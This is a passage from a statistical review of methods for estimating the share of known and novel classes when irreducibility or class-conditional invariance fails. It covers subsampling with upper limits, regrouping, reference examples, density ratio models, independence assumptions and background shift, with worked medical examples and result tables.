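κ∗ = p(x) × f(x)/h(x)

at any input the known class can produce. In the blood test example, 77% of patients with a low result have the known disease and the density ratio is 0.52, which gives 0.40. Medium results give 0.40 × 1.0 and high results 0.18 × 2.2, which also equal 0.40 before rounding. The input doesn't have to be typical of the known class.

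The data determine f/h, so knowing p at a single input gives the share. The formula is useful only if p is easier to find than the share. Suppose the hospital has a definitive but expensive test and can afford to use it on 100 patients. Testing 100 patients at random gives the share directly, with a standard error of about 0.049. Testing 100 patients with low results and applying the formula, with f/h estimated from 1,000 labelled and 1,000 test patients, gives a standard error of about 0.033. The gain is modest and relies on class-conditional invariance, which random testing does not require.

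An upper limit on p is enough if it is exact somewhere. Let b(x) be a number between p(x) and 1 for every input. Multiplying the density ratio by b(x) gives

b(x) f(x)/h(x) = κ∗ × b(x)/p(x).

The fraction b/p is always at least 1, so the left side is always at least κ∗. If b equals p at some input, the minimum of the left side is exactly κ∗. Zhu and colleagues prove a slightly more general version of this result. Irreducibility is the special case where b = 1 everywhere and p reaches 1 or comes arbitrarily close to it.

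If the limit is loose everywhere, the lowest value is still no higher than κ(F|H), because b is at most 1. The corrected estimate therefore converges to a value between the true share and the uncorrected estimate. For example, if doctors know only that at least a tenth of patients with low results have something else, they can set b = 0.9 for low results and 1 for the others, which lowers the estimate from 0.52 to 0.47. A limit of 0.6 for medium results alone would not change the estimate, because 0.6 × 1.0 is above 0.52.

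A limit that is too low has no such safeguard. If the doctors wrongly believe that at most 60% of patients with low results have the known disease, the estimate becomes 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.31. They cannot detect the mistake from the data, which are consistent with every share up to 0.52.

### Subsampling the test data

Zhu and colleagues turn this result into an algorithm that works with any existing estimator of the maximal proportion:

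1. Keep each test example x with probability b(x) and discard it otherwise.
2. Record the fraction c of test examples kept.
3. Apply the existing estimator to the labelled examples and the remaining test examples.
4. Multiply its estimate by c.

When b is the exact probability for low results and 1 elsewhere, the hospital keeps all its other patients and about 200 of the 260 patients with low results, so c = 0.94. Low results make up 200/940 = 21.3% of the remaining test data, and dividing by 0.5 gives a maximal proportion of 0.426. Multiplying by c gives 0.40.

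The algorithm discards 60 patients with low results, which is the number of patients who have low results but not the known disease. It cannot identify those patients, so it discards low-result patients at random, and about 46 of the 60 have the known disease. This doesn't affect the estimate, because the estimator uses only the distribution of results. The remaining counts are the same as if nobody without the known disease had a low result, which makes low results an anchor set.

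Subsampling adds one pass through the test data and discards few examples if b is 1 for most inputs. With Scott's estimator, the error shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n) if b is exact somewhere and some region attains the lowest ratio after subsampling. The proof takes b as given, so it does not cover the error from estimating b.

The guarantee also requires an estimator that converges to the maximal proportion, which Elkan and Noto's average does not do when classes overlap. In the blood test example, subsampling lowers this average only from 0.85 to 0.76.

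### Sources for the limit

For gamma rays, the limit comes from the shape of the spectrum. At energies the source cannot produce, every count is background. Physicists draw a straight line between the background levels on either side of the source's main peak to estimate the background under it. If the line is at 300 counts where the detector recorded 1,000, at most about 700 came from the source, so the limit is b = 0.7. This requires no extra labels, only the assumption that the background does not dip under the peak. If it does, the line is too high and the estimated share may be too low.

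In marketing, the limit comes from surveys that ask people whether they would buy the product. Zhu and colleagues assume that every type of customer is at least as likely to express interest as to buy, and that the two probabilities are equal for at least one type. The first part is plausible, but the second is much harder to satisfy. If the survey overstates every customer's chance of buying by 50%, the estimated share will be 50% too high.

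For under-reported conditions, the analyst needs a group of people who certainly have the condition, perhaps from hospital records, and data on how often they report it. The reporting rate in that group equals p. If only 95% of the group have the condition, the limit is about 5% too high, and so is any estimate that depends on the group.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that each application may need its own way of finding b. They also suggest using an expert who can label only certain kinds of input, which is probably the most realistic option for a new disease. Records from before the disease appeared can't supply the limit, because p depends on how many current patients have it and which results they get.

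### Regrouping

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, proposed an earlier correction that uses no outside knowledge. They choose a small region A and move the part of G inside it into the known class. Nothing else in the test data then produces inputs in A, so A is an anchor set for the enlarged class, whose share is

κ∗ + (1 − κ∗)G(A).

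In the blood test example, this means reclassifying the 60 other patients with low results as having the known disease. The enlarged class has 460 patients, and its share of 0.46 is closer to the true 0.40 than the uncorrected estimate of 0.52. If A is the region where G/H is lowest, regrouping multiplies the original error by H(A), which is 0.5 here. A smaller region leaves less error but makes the estimate depend on fewer examples.

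Yao and colleagues state that regrouping reduces the error when irreducibility fails and changes nothing when it holds. Zhu and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that, under irreducibility, the chosen region contains none of G, so there is nothing to regroup. Moving any part of G would then make the estimate too high.

Their more serious objection is to the practical version, which they analyse as published in 2022. An analyst can't pick out the 60 patients to reclassify, because the 260 patients with low results have no labels. The practical version instead copies the 10% of test examples that look most like the known class into the labelled sample, whatever their true class.

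Zhu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this procedure always lowers the estimate. Suppose the hospital copies all 260 patients with low results into its sample of 1,000 labelled patients. Low results then make up 760 of 1,260 labelled examples, or 60.3%, and the estimate falls from 0.52 to 0.26/0.603 = 0.43. If the true share is 0.40, the new estimate is closer. But the same counts also fit a true share of 0.52, in which case irreducibility holds and the new estimate is 0.09 too low. The procedure gives 0.43 in both cases because it uses only the labelled and test data.

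### The 2023 experiments

Zhu and colleagues compared four existing estimators with and without each correction, at true shares of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The gamma-ray data came from a physics simulation with 50,000 particles in each sample. Caesium-137 was the known class, and the background was 80% cobalt-60 and 20% natural radiation from the ground. A second test imitated the marketing problem with normal distributions, and a small neural network estimated the limit from 4,000 labelled "survey" examples. The table gives the average absolute errors.

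| Estimator | Gamma rays: alone | Regrouping | Subsampling | Normal data: alone | Regrouping | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDPUL | 0.045 | 0.117 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Kernel method | 0.163 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| TIcE | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.019 | 0.128 | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.067 |

Subsampling reduced the error in seven of the eight comparisons. The gamma-ray results are the most convincing because the limit came from the spectrum, without any labelled background. However, Zhu and colleagues had to rewrite three of the four estimators for binned data because the original programs worked badly on it.

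Regrouping more than doubled DEDPUL's error on gamma rays, mainly when the true share was large, because it makes the estimate converge to the wrong value. If the two samples are the same size and the copied examples, 10% of the test data, all come from an anchor set, that value is 1.1κ∗/(1 + κ∗), where κ∗ is the true share. For a true share of 0.75, this gives 0.47, an error of 0.28, close to the actual errors of 0.284 for DEDPUL and 0.289 for Elkan and Noto's method.

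Subsampling raised the error only for Elkan and Noto's method on the normal data, from 0.045 to 0.067. When the true share was 0.5 or 0.75, the method's estimates were already too low on average, and subsampling lowered them further.

Subsampling also made the other estimators worse in some cases when the known class was common. On the normal data, it reduced the kernel method's error from 0.102 to 0.013 at a true share of 0.1, but increased it from 0.018 to 0.036 at 0.75. The lowest value of g/h in this test is about 0.09, so the maximal proportion is 0.08 too high at a share of 0.1 but only 0.02 too high at 0.75. An error in the limit changes the estimate proportionally, so it matters more for larger shares. If the network's limit is 5% too low at the input that determines the estimate, the estimate falls by 0.005 at a share of 0.1 and by 0.04 at 0.75.

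Zhu and colleagues also used four standard data sets, including mushrooms and handwritten digits. They made irreducibility fail by moving 10% or 20% of the known class into the rest of the data. In the version that imitates marketing, subsampling reduced DEDPUL's average error from 0.044 to 0.023, while regrouping increased it to 0.087.

However, the class proportions in this version's extra labelled data nearly matched the true ones. The data contained κ∗n examples of the known class and 0.95(1 − κ∗)n of the other, where n is the size of the test sample. Counting the labels would have given the true share to within 0.013, with an average error of about 0.009. The comparison therefore shows that subsampling can use labelled data, but an analyst with such data would not have needed subsampling. Real surveys would be less representative, and a method that requires only an upper limit becomes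 useful in that case.

A final experiment used two normal distributions that satisfy irreducibility. When the known class's true share was 0.75, DEDPUL's estimate was on average 0.012 too high without a correction, 0.015 too low with subsampling and 0.282 too low with regrouping. The limit came from 2,000 labelled examples of the test distribution. Counting the known-class examples among them would have estimated that share with a standard error of 0.01.

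### Reference examples of something new

Ye and colleagues use a different kind of outside knowledge, a set of reference examples that stands in for the novel class. They use a classifier for the known classes and a detector that gives the probability that an input belongs to a known class. They mainly assume that both models give correct probabilities on the original data and that the novel class has the same distribution as the reference examples. The second assumption reduces the problem to ordinary label shift, because there are then labelled examples to represent every class, including the novel one.

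The first of the three stages finds the mix of known and novel examples that the detector's probabilities presuppose. Let μ₁ be the detector's average output on known examples and μ₀ its average on reference examples. If the outputs are correct for a mix with known share ρ, their average over that mix must be ρ itself, so ρ = ρμ₁ + (1 − ρ)μ₀ and

ρ = μ₀/(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

The second stage runs expectation-maximisation on the test data, treating the novel class as one more class, to find the class proportions that make those data most likely.

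The third stage corrects the known classes' total share in case the detector's outputs are not correct probabilities. If m is the detector's average output on the test data, the corrected share is

(m − μ₀)/(μ₁ − μ₀).

Suppose the hospital had reference patients whose results followed exactly the same distribution as the other patients' results, and trained a detector on equal numbers of these reference patients and patients with the known disease. The detector would output 0.83 for a low result, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.25 for a high one. The average outputs are μ₁ = 0.617, μ₀ = 0.383 and m = 0.477, so the share is (m − μ₀)/(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0.093/0.233 = 0.40, even though every result occurs in both groups and irreducibility fails.

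The correction requires the detector's average output on known examples to be the same in the test data as in the labelled data, but it does not require correct probabilities. The requirement holds if the average is equal for every known class, or if the known classes keep their relative shares. With several diseases whose prevalence changes, the hospital would need the average to be equal for every known class, which it can check on labelled examples.

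It can't check the reference examples in the same way. If the detector's average output on the real novel class is ν instead of μ₀, the estimate converges to

κ∗ + (1 − κ∗)(ν − μ₀)/(μ₁ − μ₀),

where κ∗ is now the total share of the known classes. This has the same form as the error from a failure of irreducibility, except that it can go in either direction. For example, suppose the averages are 0.9 for known diseases and 0.1 for the reference examples, but 0.3 for the new disease because it resembles one of the known ones. A true known share of 0.4 then becomes 0.55. The correction depends on the novel class only through this one average, so the reference examples can differ from it in other ways.

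In their experiments, Ye and colleagues made their reference examples of unseen classes by blending photographs of the known classes with random noise, rather than collecting real ones. This takes little effort and is always possible, but there is no general reason to expect a detector to respond to noisy photographs of cats as it would to an unseen animal.

The error depended on the detector. One CIFAR-10 setting had as many novel examples as known ones, moderately changed class shares, and novel images that resembled the known classes. There, the squared error averaged over classes was 0.026 with a detector that uses the classifier's largest raw score and 0.068 with another detector, OpenMax. Three methods that assume no novel class had errors of about 0.17. When there was only one novel example for every 100 known ones, expectation-maximisation without a novel class did at least as well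 as either detector.

The choice of detector mattered more on ImageNet-200, which has 200 known classes. With equal numbers of known and novel examples, the error was 0.19 with the raw-score detector, 0.70 with OpenMax and 0.44 with a simple baseline. For novel images quite unlike the known classes, the raw-score and OpenMax errors were 0.12 and 2.50, respectively. Using the estimated shares to correct the classifier raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and often by almost nothing.

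A hospital could replace the noisy images with data from patients who have other rare diseases, but it would have to guess which of those diseases the new one resembles. An analyst with neither a reference set nor a limit on p can instead restrict the mathematical form of the class distributions, as Liu and colleagues do.

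## Density-ratio and independence assumptions as replacements

Two other kinds of assumption let the novel class overlap the known classes everywhere and restrict its shape instead. Liu and colleagues assume a formula for the ratio between class densities. Hirose and colleagues, and Kanamori and colleagues, assume that two features are independent within a class.

### The density ratio model

Choose one known class as a baseline and call its density h₁. Under the density ratio model, every other class, including the novel one, has a density of the form

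h₁(x) exp[α + βᵀφ(x)].

Here φ(x) is a list of features that the analyst chooses in advance, such as the raw measurements, their squares and products, or, for images, the output of one layer of a neural network trained on other data. The analyst estimates a separate α and β for each class. The baseline can have any shape. Normally distributed classes with equal covariance satisfy the model with φ(x) = x, and those with different covariances satisfy it once φ also includes squares and products.

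With one known class, the density ratio becomes

f(x)/h(x) = κ∗ + (1 − κ∗) exp[α + βᵀφ(x)].

The true share κ∗ is the constant term in a curve formed by adding a constant and an exponential. If φ takes enough different values, only one constant fits the curve. The same reasoning applies with several known classes, where f/h₁ is a constant plus several exponentials with different coefficients.

Take the earlier example of a blood marker with mean 0 in both groups, variance 1 in the known disease and variance 4 in everyone else. The true share is 0.3, but estimates of the maximal proportion converge to 0.65 because irreducibility fails. The density ratio model holds with φ(x) = x², since g(x)/h(x) = ½ exp(3x²/8). The analyst can then find the share from three values of f/h:

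| x² | f(x)/h(x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.809 |
| 2 | 1.041 |

The ratio rises by 0.159 and then by 0.232. These increases come entirely from the exponential, because the constant doesn't change, so the exponential grows by a factor of 0.232/0.159 ≈ 1.455 at each step. To gain 0.159 in the first step, it must start at 0.159/0.455 ≈ 0.35. Subtracting 0.35 from 0.65 leaves the true share, 0.30.

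This works only if the features can capture the shape of the true g/h. With φ(x) = x alone, the modelled ratio can only rise or only fall as x increases, but the true ratio is lowest in the middle.

Liu and colleagues prove that the shares are identifiable if the novel share is above zero, the classes differ, and no feature is a linear combination of the others. With finitely many possible inputs, these conditions do not guarantee identifiability. In the three-result blood test, the analyst could use one feature that marks medium results and another that marks high ones. These features meet the conditions but let g/h take any positive values, so every share between 0 and 0.52 still fits.

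### Repeated logistic regression

Because the baseline has no formula, Liu and colleagues use empirical likelihood, which gives every observed input, labelled or not, its own probability under the baseline class. Each other class's α and β then determine its probabilities at the same inputs, which must also sum to one. They choose the shares, coefficients and baseline probabilities that together make all the data most likely.

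An expectation-maximisation algorithm finds it:

1. Guess the shares and coefficients.
2. Compute the probability of each class for every test example.
3. Average these probabilities over the test data to get new shares.
4. Fit a multinomial logistic regression, an ordinary classifier for several classes, to all the examples together. A labelled example counts once, for its own class. A test example counts towards every class, weighted by its probabilities from step 2.
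5. Correct the intercepts for the class sizes in the pooled data, and return to step 2.

A patient with a low blood result might count in the regression as 0.77 of a patient with the known disease and 0.23 of a patient with the new one. Each round re-estimates the novel class's distribution as well as the class shares, whereas expectation-maximisation for ordinary label shift updates only the shares. Standard statistical software can do step 4. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can converge to a local maximum, so Liu and colleagues recommend trying several starting points.

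To get a confidence interval for one class's share, the analyst fixes that share at a candidate value, refits the other parameters and records how far the log-likelihood drops from its maximum. The 95% interval contains every candidate for which twice the drop is at most 3.84. In large samples, the interval contains the true share about 95% of the time, and the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of examples.

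These results require every share, including the novel one, to be strictly between 0 and 1. If there is no novel class, its α and β can take any values without changing the likelihood, and the 3.84 threshold is no longer justified. The theory therefore covers estimating the size of a novel class known to exist, but not testing whether one exists. An upper confidence limit on the maximal proportion can provide such a test without a formula.

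### Four normal classes and 2,000 phones

Liu and colleagues tested the estimates with the same simulation as in their test of wrong class shares. The four classes were normally distributed, with six features and the same covariance. Each of 1,000 repetitions had 1,200 labelled and 1,200 test examples. The table shows the results for three of the classes when the labelled classes were the same size. Relative bias is the average error as a percentage of the true share, and coverage is how often the 95% interval contained the true share.

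| | Known class 2 | Known class 3 | Novel class |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Density ratio model, relative bias | 0.0% | −1.0% | 0.75% |
| Density ratio model, root mean square error | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Density ratio model, coverage | 95.1% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| PULSE, relative bias | 12.5% | −5.0% | 6.0% |
| PULSE, root mean square error | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.101 |

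The results were much the same when half of the labelled examples came from a single class.

Despite PULSE's bias here, the shares are identifiable without the density ratio model. The four means form a tetrahedron, so none lies in the convex hull of the others and the classes are jointly irreducible. However, the simulation lacks an anchor set. The novel class's mean is only about 1.7 standard deviations from the means of two known classes, so nearly pure regions exist only far out in the tails. Bias accounts for only 0.024 of PULSE's error in the novel share, against a total of 0.101, and the rest is variation from one sample to the next.

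The simulation used normal classes with equal covariance, which satisfy the density ratio model exactly with φ(x) = x. It therefore shows how well the method works when its assumption is true.

For a test on real data, Liu and colleagues used 2,000 mobile phones with 20 features each, divided equally into four price ranges. They treated the most expensive range as the novel class, labelled half of the phones in each of the other three ranges, and put the remaining 1,250 phones in the test set.

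| Price range | True share | Density ratio model | 95% interval | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.207 | 0.185–0.230 | 0.112 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.188 | 0.166–0.210 | 0.133 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.191 | 0.170–0.214 | 0.368 |
| Highest (novel) | 0.4 | 0.414 | 0.387–0.442 | 0.388 |

All four intervals contain the true shares. PULSE's estimate was slightly closer for the novel class, but its estimate for the third price range was nearly twice the true share. Its first classifier probably misclassified many of the most expensive phones into the range just below. The density ratio method also classified 94.5% of held-out phones correctly, compared with 78.9% for PULSE.

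The intervals are almost as narrow as they would be if every label were known. A random sample of 1,250 labelled phones would give margins of about 0.022 for a share of 0.2 and 0.027 for a share of 0.4, and the method's margins are 0.022 and 0.028. In the simulation, however, the error in the novel share was nearly three times what sampling alone would cause. The price ranges therefore seem to overlap very little under the fitted model, so the phones are a weak test of how well the method works when classes overlap. Liu and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong formula to future work.

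### How much the formula decides

In the three-result blood test, the choice of features determines the density ratio model's answer and the data contribute little, which is one objection to the model. Suppose the analyst uses a single feature that scores low, medium and high results as 0, 1 and 2. The density ratios are 0.52, 1 and 2.2, which rise by 0.48 and then 1.2. The exponential therefore starts at 0.32 and grows by a factor of 2.5 at each step, so the estimated share is 0.52 − 0.32 = 0.20. If the analyst scores a high result as 1.68 instead of 2, the estimate is 0.40. As the score for a high result rises from just above 1 to about 2.2, the estimated share falls from about 0.52 to 0, and the model fits the counts perfectly at every score in that range.

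More possible inputs make the formula testable in principle, because a curve with a few coefficients can't pass through a hundred arbitrary points. In practice, two different formulas can be very hard to tell apart. In the example with variances 1 and 4, suppose the analyst uses φ(x) = |x| instead of x². The curve

0.622 + 0.0282 exp(1.895|x|)

stays within 3% of the true f/h for all marker levels between −2.5 and 2.5, a range that contains 99% of the known class. But its constant implies a share of 0.62 when the true share is 0.30. Only about 12 of 1,000 labelled examples would fall outside that range, which is too few to reveal the difference.

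Ecologists have argued over the same issue. They often have records of where a species was seen and a background sample of places in the region, but no reliable records of absence. This is a PU problem in which the known class's share is the species' prevalence, the fraction of places it occupies. *Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data* (2012) estimates the probability of occurrence by maximum likelihood. It criticises the widely used program MAXENT because its predictions are extremely sensitive to a background prevalence that MAXENT does not objectively estimate. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and William Fithian replied in 2013 that nobody can learn prevalence from such data without unjustified simplifying assumptions.

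The likelihood method assumes that the probability of occurrence p(x) follows a logistic curve, which is equivalent to the two-class density ratio model. The data determine only the ratio of p(x) to the prevalence, so halving both fits the data equally well. The logistic assumption rules out the halved curve only because half of a logistic curve is not logistic. If p(x) never exceeds 10%, however, the odds on the halved curve are within about 5% of those on an exactly logistic curve. The estimated prevalence of a scarce species therefore depends on a deviation of a few per cent in a curve whose exact form nobody knows.

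Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, found that a related method, which also relies on a parametric form, was fragile and often unreliable even when the conditions said to justify it were met. They propose using local knowledge about the probability of presence instead of a prevalence fixed in advance. This resembles Zhu and colleagues' correction, where the probability at one input is enough to determine the share.

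The likelihood method also needs a random sample of the places where the species occurs. This requirement is the ecological version of class-conditional invariance. *Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data* warns that museum and herbarium records may not provide such a sample.

The objection is strongest when the features are very flexible, when there are few inputs, or when the known class is rare everywhere. An analyst with several known classes can at least use labelled data alone to check whether the chosen features describe the ratios among those classes. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the formula for those ratios with a neural network. But the novel class would still need a formula, because the formula separates it from the known classes.

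### Two symptoms that are independent in the rest of the data

Hirose and colleagues assume that two features are independent within a class, meaning that once the class is known, the value of one gives no information about the other. They need no formula for the densities. With one known class, the features must be independent in G, the rest of the test data. Independence within the known class would not help estimate the share, because the labelled examples already reveal H.

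Suppose the hospital records fever and cough. Of the patients with the known disease, 70% have both, 10% only fever, 10% only cough and 10% neither. The table shows 1,000 test patients and how many remain after subtracting those with the known disease, under three candidate values for that disease's share.

| Symptoms | Test patients | Rest if the share is 0.2 | Rest if the share is 0.4 | Rest if the share is 0.6 |
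|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 430 | 290 | 150 | 10 |
| Fever only | 190 | 170 | 150 | 130 |
| Cough only | 190 | 170 | 150 | 130 |
| Neither | 190 | 170 | 150 | 130 |

If the share is 0.2, 63% of the remaining patients with fever also have a cough, compared with 50% of those without fever. At 0.6, the figures are 7% and 50%. At 0.4, both are 50%, so the symptoms are independent and the estimate is 0.4. The maximal proportion is 0.43/0.7 = 0.61, so irreducibility fails and an estimator that relies on it would overestimate the share by 0.21.

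For general features, the candidate remainder is Gκ = (F − κH)/(1 − κ). Under independence, the average of the product x₁x₂ over Gκ equals the product of the two averages. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in κ whose coefficients are averages over the labelled and test data, so the method needs neither a classifier nor density estimates. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the constant is large if the features barely distinguish the classes.

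A quadratic equation can have two solutions. In the example they are 0.4 and 1.9, and only 0.4 is possible because a share can't exceed 1. In other cases both solutions are possible. Suppose the known disease usually causes either fever or cough but not both, so that 13% of its patients have both, 37% only fever, 37% only cough and 13% neither. If the test counts, in the same order, are 58, 202, 202 and 538, subtracting the known-disease patients leaves 6, 54, 54 and 486 at a share of 0.4, and 32, 128, 128 and 512 at a share of 0.2. Fever and cough are independent in both remainders, so the independence assumption can't determine which share is correct. Hirose and colleagues suggest solving the equation again with different functions of the features and keeping the solution that works both times. A yes-or-no symptom has no other useful functions, so the hospital would need a second pair of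 symptoms.

The method can also estimate the shares in two unlabelled samples with different class proportions, such as patients from two hospitals. In that case it needs an independent pair for each class, but the pairs can differ from class to class.

### When the symptoms are slightly dependent

Independence in G is a strong assumption when G combines several diseases. Even if fever and cough are independent within each disease, they will be correlated in the mixture if some diseases often cause both and others rarely cause either.

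Suppose fever and cough have a correlation of 0.2 among the 600 other patients, of whom 180 have both, 120 have only fever, 120 have only cough and 180 have neither. The known disease is the same as in the table, and the true share is still 0.4. The quadratic equation then gives 0.56, which is closer to the true share than the maximal proportion, now 0.66, but still far from it.

Hirose and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in simulations with two unlabelled samples of 2,000 examples and true shares of 0.8 and 0.2. As they raised the dependence setting from 0 to 0.2, the average error for the first share grew from 0.026 to 0.132. An error of 0.13 would matter to most users, although the researchers describe the errors under weak violations as small.

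They also propose a weaker assumption, under which two features must be independent only among examples with the same value of a third. For example, fever and cough might both depend on age but be independent among patients of the same age. For each candidate share, the method estimates each feature's average at every age with kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of curve fitting, and checks whether the deviations from these averages are uncorrelated. This takes more computation, but in the simulations the error for the first share rose only from 0.008 to 0.037 under the same change in dependence.

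### Testing for independence without labels

An ordinary test of independence within a class needs examples of that class. Hirose and colleagues avoid this by testing a weighted difference of the two samples. They estimate the share, subtract the known class and use kernel mean embeddings to measure how far the joint distribution of the two features is from the product of their marginals. The test allows for the error in the estimated share.

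With a correlation of 0.2 in one class, the test rejected independence in 57% of simulations with 500 examples in each sample and in 92% with 1,000. When independence held, the test rejected it about 4% of the time. The version that tests independence given a third feature detected the same correlation in only 20% of simulations with 1,000 examples in each sample.

The test can only find dependence that remains after the estimator has chosen the share. For two yes-or-no symptoms, none remains, because the estimator makes their covariance zero, which is enough to make them independent. The mistaken share of 0.56 therefore passes the test. Features with more possible values can still be dependent when their covariance is zero, so the test can work for them.

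### The evidence from real features

In their main comparison, Hirose and colleagues used simulated normal data and three standard data sets. They moved 20% of the known class into the rest of the data to make irreducibility fail. They then split the features into two halves and drew each half separately within each class to make the halves independent within each class. Each sample had 2,000 examples, and the table shows average absolute errors over true shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

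| Data | Independence | DEDPUL | KM2 | Elkan and Noto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| Shuttle | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.152 | 0.075 |
| Wine | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.129 | 0.110 |
| Dry beans | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.029 | 0.107 |

The independence method won on all four, but the experiment guaranteed its assumption and broke the one its competitors rely on.

Hirose and colleagues searched breast tumour and dry bean data to see whether independent features occur naturally. They found 88 and 86 suitable feature pairs in the two tumour classes, but only two and four in the two bean classes. With a true share of 0.5, the average errors ranged from 0.018 to 0.050. However, they used the true class labels to find these pairs, and a hospital has no labels for a new disease. It would have to choose the features from medical knowledge or run the label-free test on many pairs,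 some of which would pass by chance. They leave an efficient search for future work.

### Several classes and several mixtures

Kanamori and colleagues extend the idea to any number of classes. They start from several samples, all of them unlabelled, that contain the same classes in different proportions. They look for weights, some of them negative, that combine the samples into a distribution in which two features are independent. Under their conditions, every such combination is the distribution of one of the original classes.

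This works because mixing usually creates dependence. If two features are independent within each of two classes, a mixture with weights w and 1 − w has covariance

w(1 − w) × (difference in the first feature's mean) × (difference in the second feature's mean).

If both means differ, this is zero only when w is 0 or 1, which leaves a single class.

The theorem requires at least as many samples as classes, and the class proportions must differ enough across samples that no sample is redundant. The features must also distinguish the classes well. If the same two features are independent within each of three classes, at least one of those features needs three or more possible values.

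Finally, the theorem requires that no combination involving a class with dependent features becomes independent by accident. The test counts of 58, 202, 202 and 538 are an example of such an accident. Kanamori and colleagues show that, for two features with a and b possible values, accidents typically require very special distributions if (a − 1)(b − 1) exceeds the number of weights that can vary. Both numbers are 1 in the example, but with three levels of fever and three of cough, (a − 1)(b − 1) would be 4.

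Open set label shift needs no extra samples under this theorem, because the labelled sets for k known diseases and the test set make k + 1 samples for k + 1 classes. The combination that recovers the new disease gives the test set a positive weight and each known disease a weight of zero or less. Dividing a known disease's weight by the test set's weight and changing the sign gives that disease's share of the test set. A second test set with different proportions could separate two new diseases, provided each has its own independent pair of features or both share a suitable pair.

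The weights become large when the novel class is rare. If that class makes up 7% of the test data, the test data's weight is 1/0.07 ≈ 14, so sampling errors in the test data grow 14-fold. The search also needs a limit on the total size of the weights. A limit of 10, which one of the paper's experiments uses, would exclude any novel share below 18%.

The estimator, PM-MMD, uses the same kind of kernel distance as the independence test. It searches for weights that make the distance small, scores the candidates on held-out data and keeps the best ones that differ clearly from one another. The search can stop at a local minimum. If the features are slightly dependent, the error in the recovered class grows at most in proportion to the dependence. When a class has no independent pair, the method can complete the estimates in some cases, but only by assuming irreducibility again.

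Kanamori and colleagues tested PM-MMD on cells from lymphoma patients, using measurements of fluorescent markers on each cell. They mixed three cell populations into three unlabelled samples and specified the marker pairs in advance. When each sample was 80% one population and 10% each of the others, PM-MMD's error was 0.108 relative to the size of the whole table of shares, or roughly 0.05 per share. A method that repeatedly applies Best Bin Estimation to pairs of samples had an error of 0.182. The best competitor, which infers the shares from a classifier's predicted probabilities, had an error of 0.098. When the samples were more alike, at 60%, 20% and 20%, PM-MMD had a lower error than that competitor (0.207 versus 0.254).

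With only two populations, the older methods had smaller errors. When the samples contained 70% and 30% of one population, the errors were 0.031 for Best Bin Estimation, 0.037 for KM2 and 0.207 for PM-MMD. At 85% and 15%, they were 0.014, 0.032 and 0.039. Experts had defined the populations by drawing boundaries around groups of cells, so each population probably had a large region with almost no cells from the other. Best Bin Estimation requires such a region, and an analyst who has one gains little from assuming independence.

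## When the known classes change between training and test

The estimators in the previous sections all assume that the labelled examples still describe the known classes in the test data. According to *Open-Set Learning Under Covariate Shift* (2024), earlier work on unseen classes typically made this assumption. It often fails in hospitals. In *Birds of an Odd Feather*, Wald and Saria (2023) describe a Michigan hospital where staff turned off a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening complication, because it raised so many false alarms at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. COVID-19 patients were new, but the other patients had also changed, because only people with urgent needs came early in the pandemic and those with planned surgery returned later.

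### Known patients counted as novel

Suppose a known disease first causes swollen glands, which go down as a rash appears. Half of the labelled patients have swollen glands and the other half have the rash. Nothing else in the test data causes either sign, so both are anchor sets. The test patients came to the hospital sooner, so only 40% of those with the known disease have the rash. Of 1,000 test patients, 500 have the known disease and 500 have a new one.

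| Sign | Labelled patients | Test patients | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 50% | 200 | 0.4 |
| Swollen glands | 50% | 300 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0% | 500 | – |

The known disease's true share is 0.5, but an estimator that takes the lowest ratio returns 0.4 and so counts 100 patients with the known disease as novel. If there were no new disease, 400 of the 1,000 patients would have the rash, and the estimator would report a novel share of 20%. If every patient had come in before the rash appeared, the lowest ratio would be zero and the estimator would count the whole test set as novel.

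Write h_T for the known class's density at test time. The density ratio is then

f(x)/h(x) = κ∗h_T(x)/h(x) + (1 − κ∗)g(x)/h(x).

Both h and h_T sum to one, so unless they are identical, h_T/h is below 1 somewhere. Overlap raises the lowest ratio, while a change in the known class tends to lower it, so the two errors can offset each other and go unnoticed.

Elkan and Noto's averaging estimator does much better here. With equal sample sizes it returns 0.49, because the low ratio for the rash and the high ratio for swollen glands nearly cancel. An analyst who is confident that the classes don't overlap but less sure that the known class has stayed the same may therefore prefer the average to the minimum.

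### Why an anchor set no longer identifies the novel class

In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria define background shift as any difference between the labelled data and the test data from known classes, whether in the inputs, the labels or the relationship between them. Examples include ordinary label shift and a change in a disease's symptoms.

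They prove that strong positivity, where each known class has its own anchor set, is no longer enough to identify the novel class once such changes can occur. Their proof uses four possible inputs, shown here as test results, with the rare ones set at 1%.

| Result | Disease A, labelled | Disease B, labelled | Test data | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
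| 2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | – | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | Known | Novel |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | Novel | Known |

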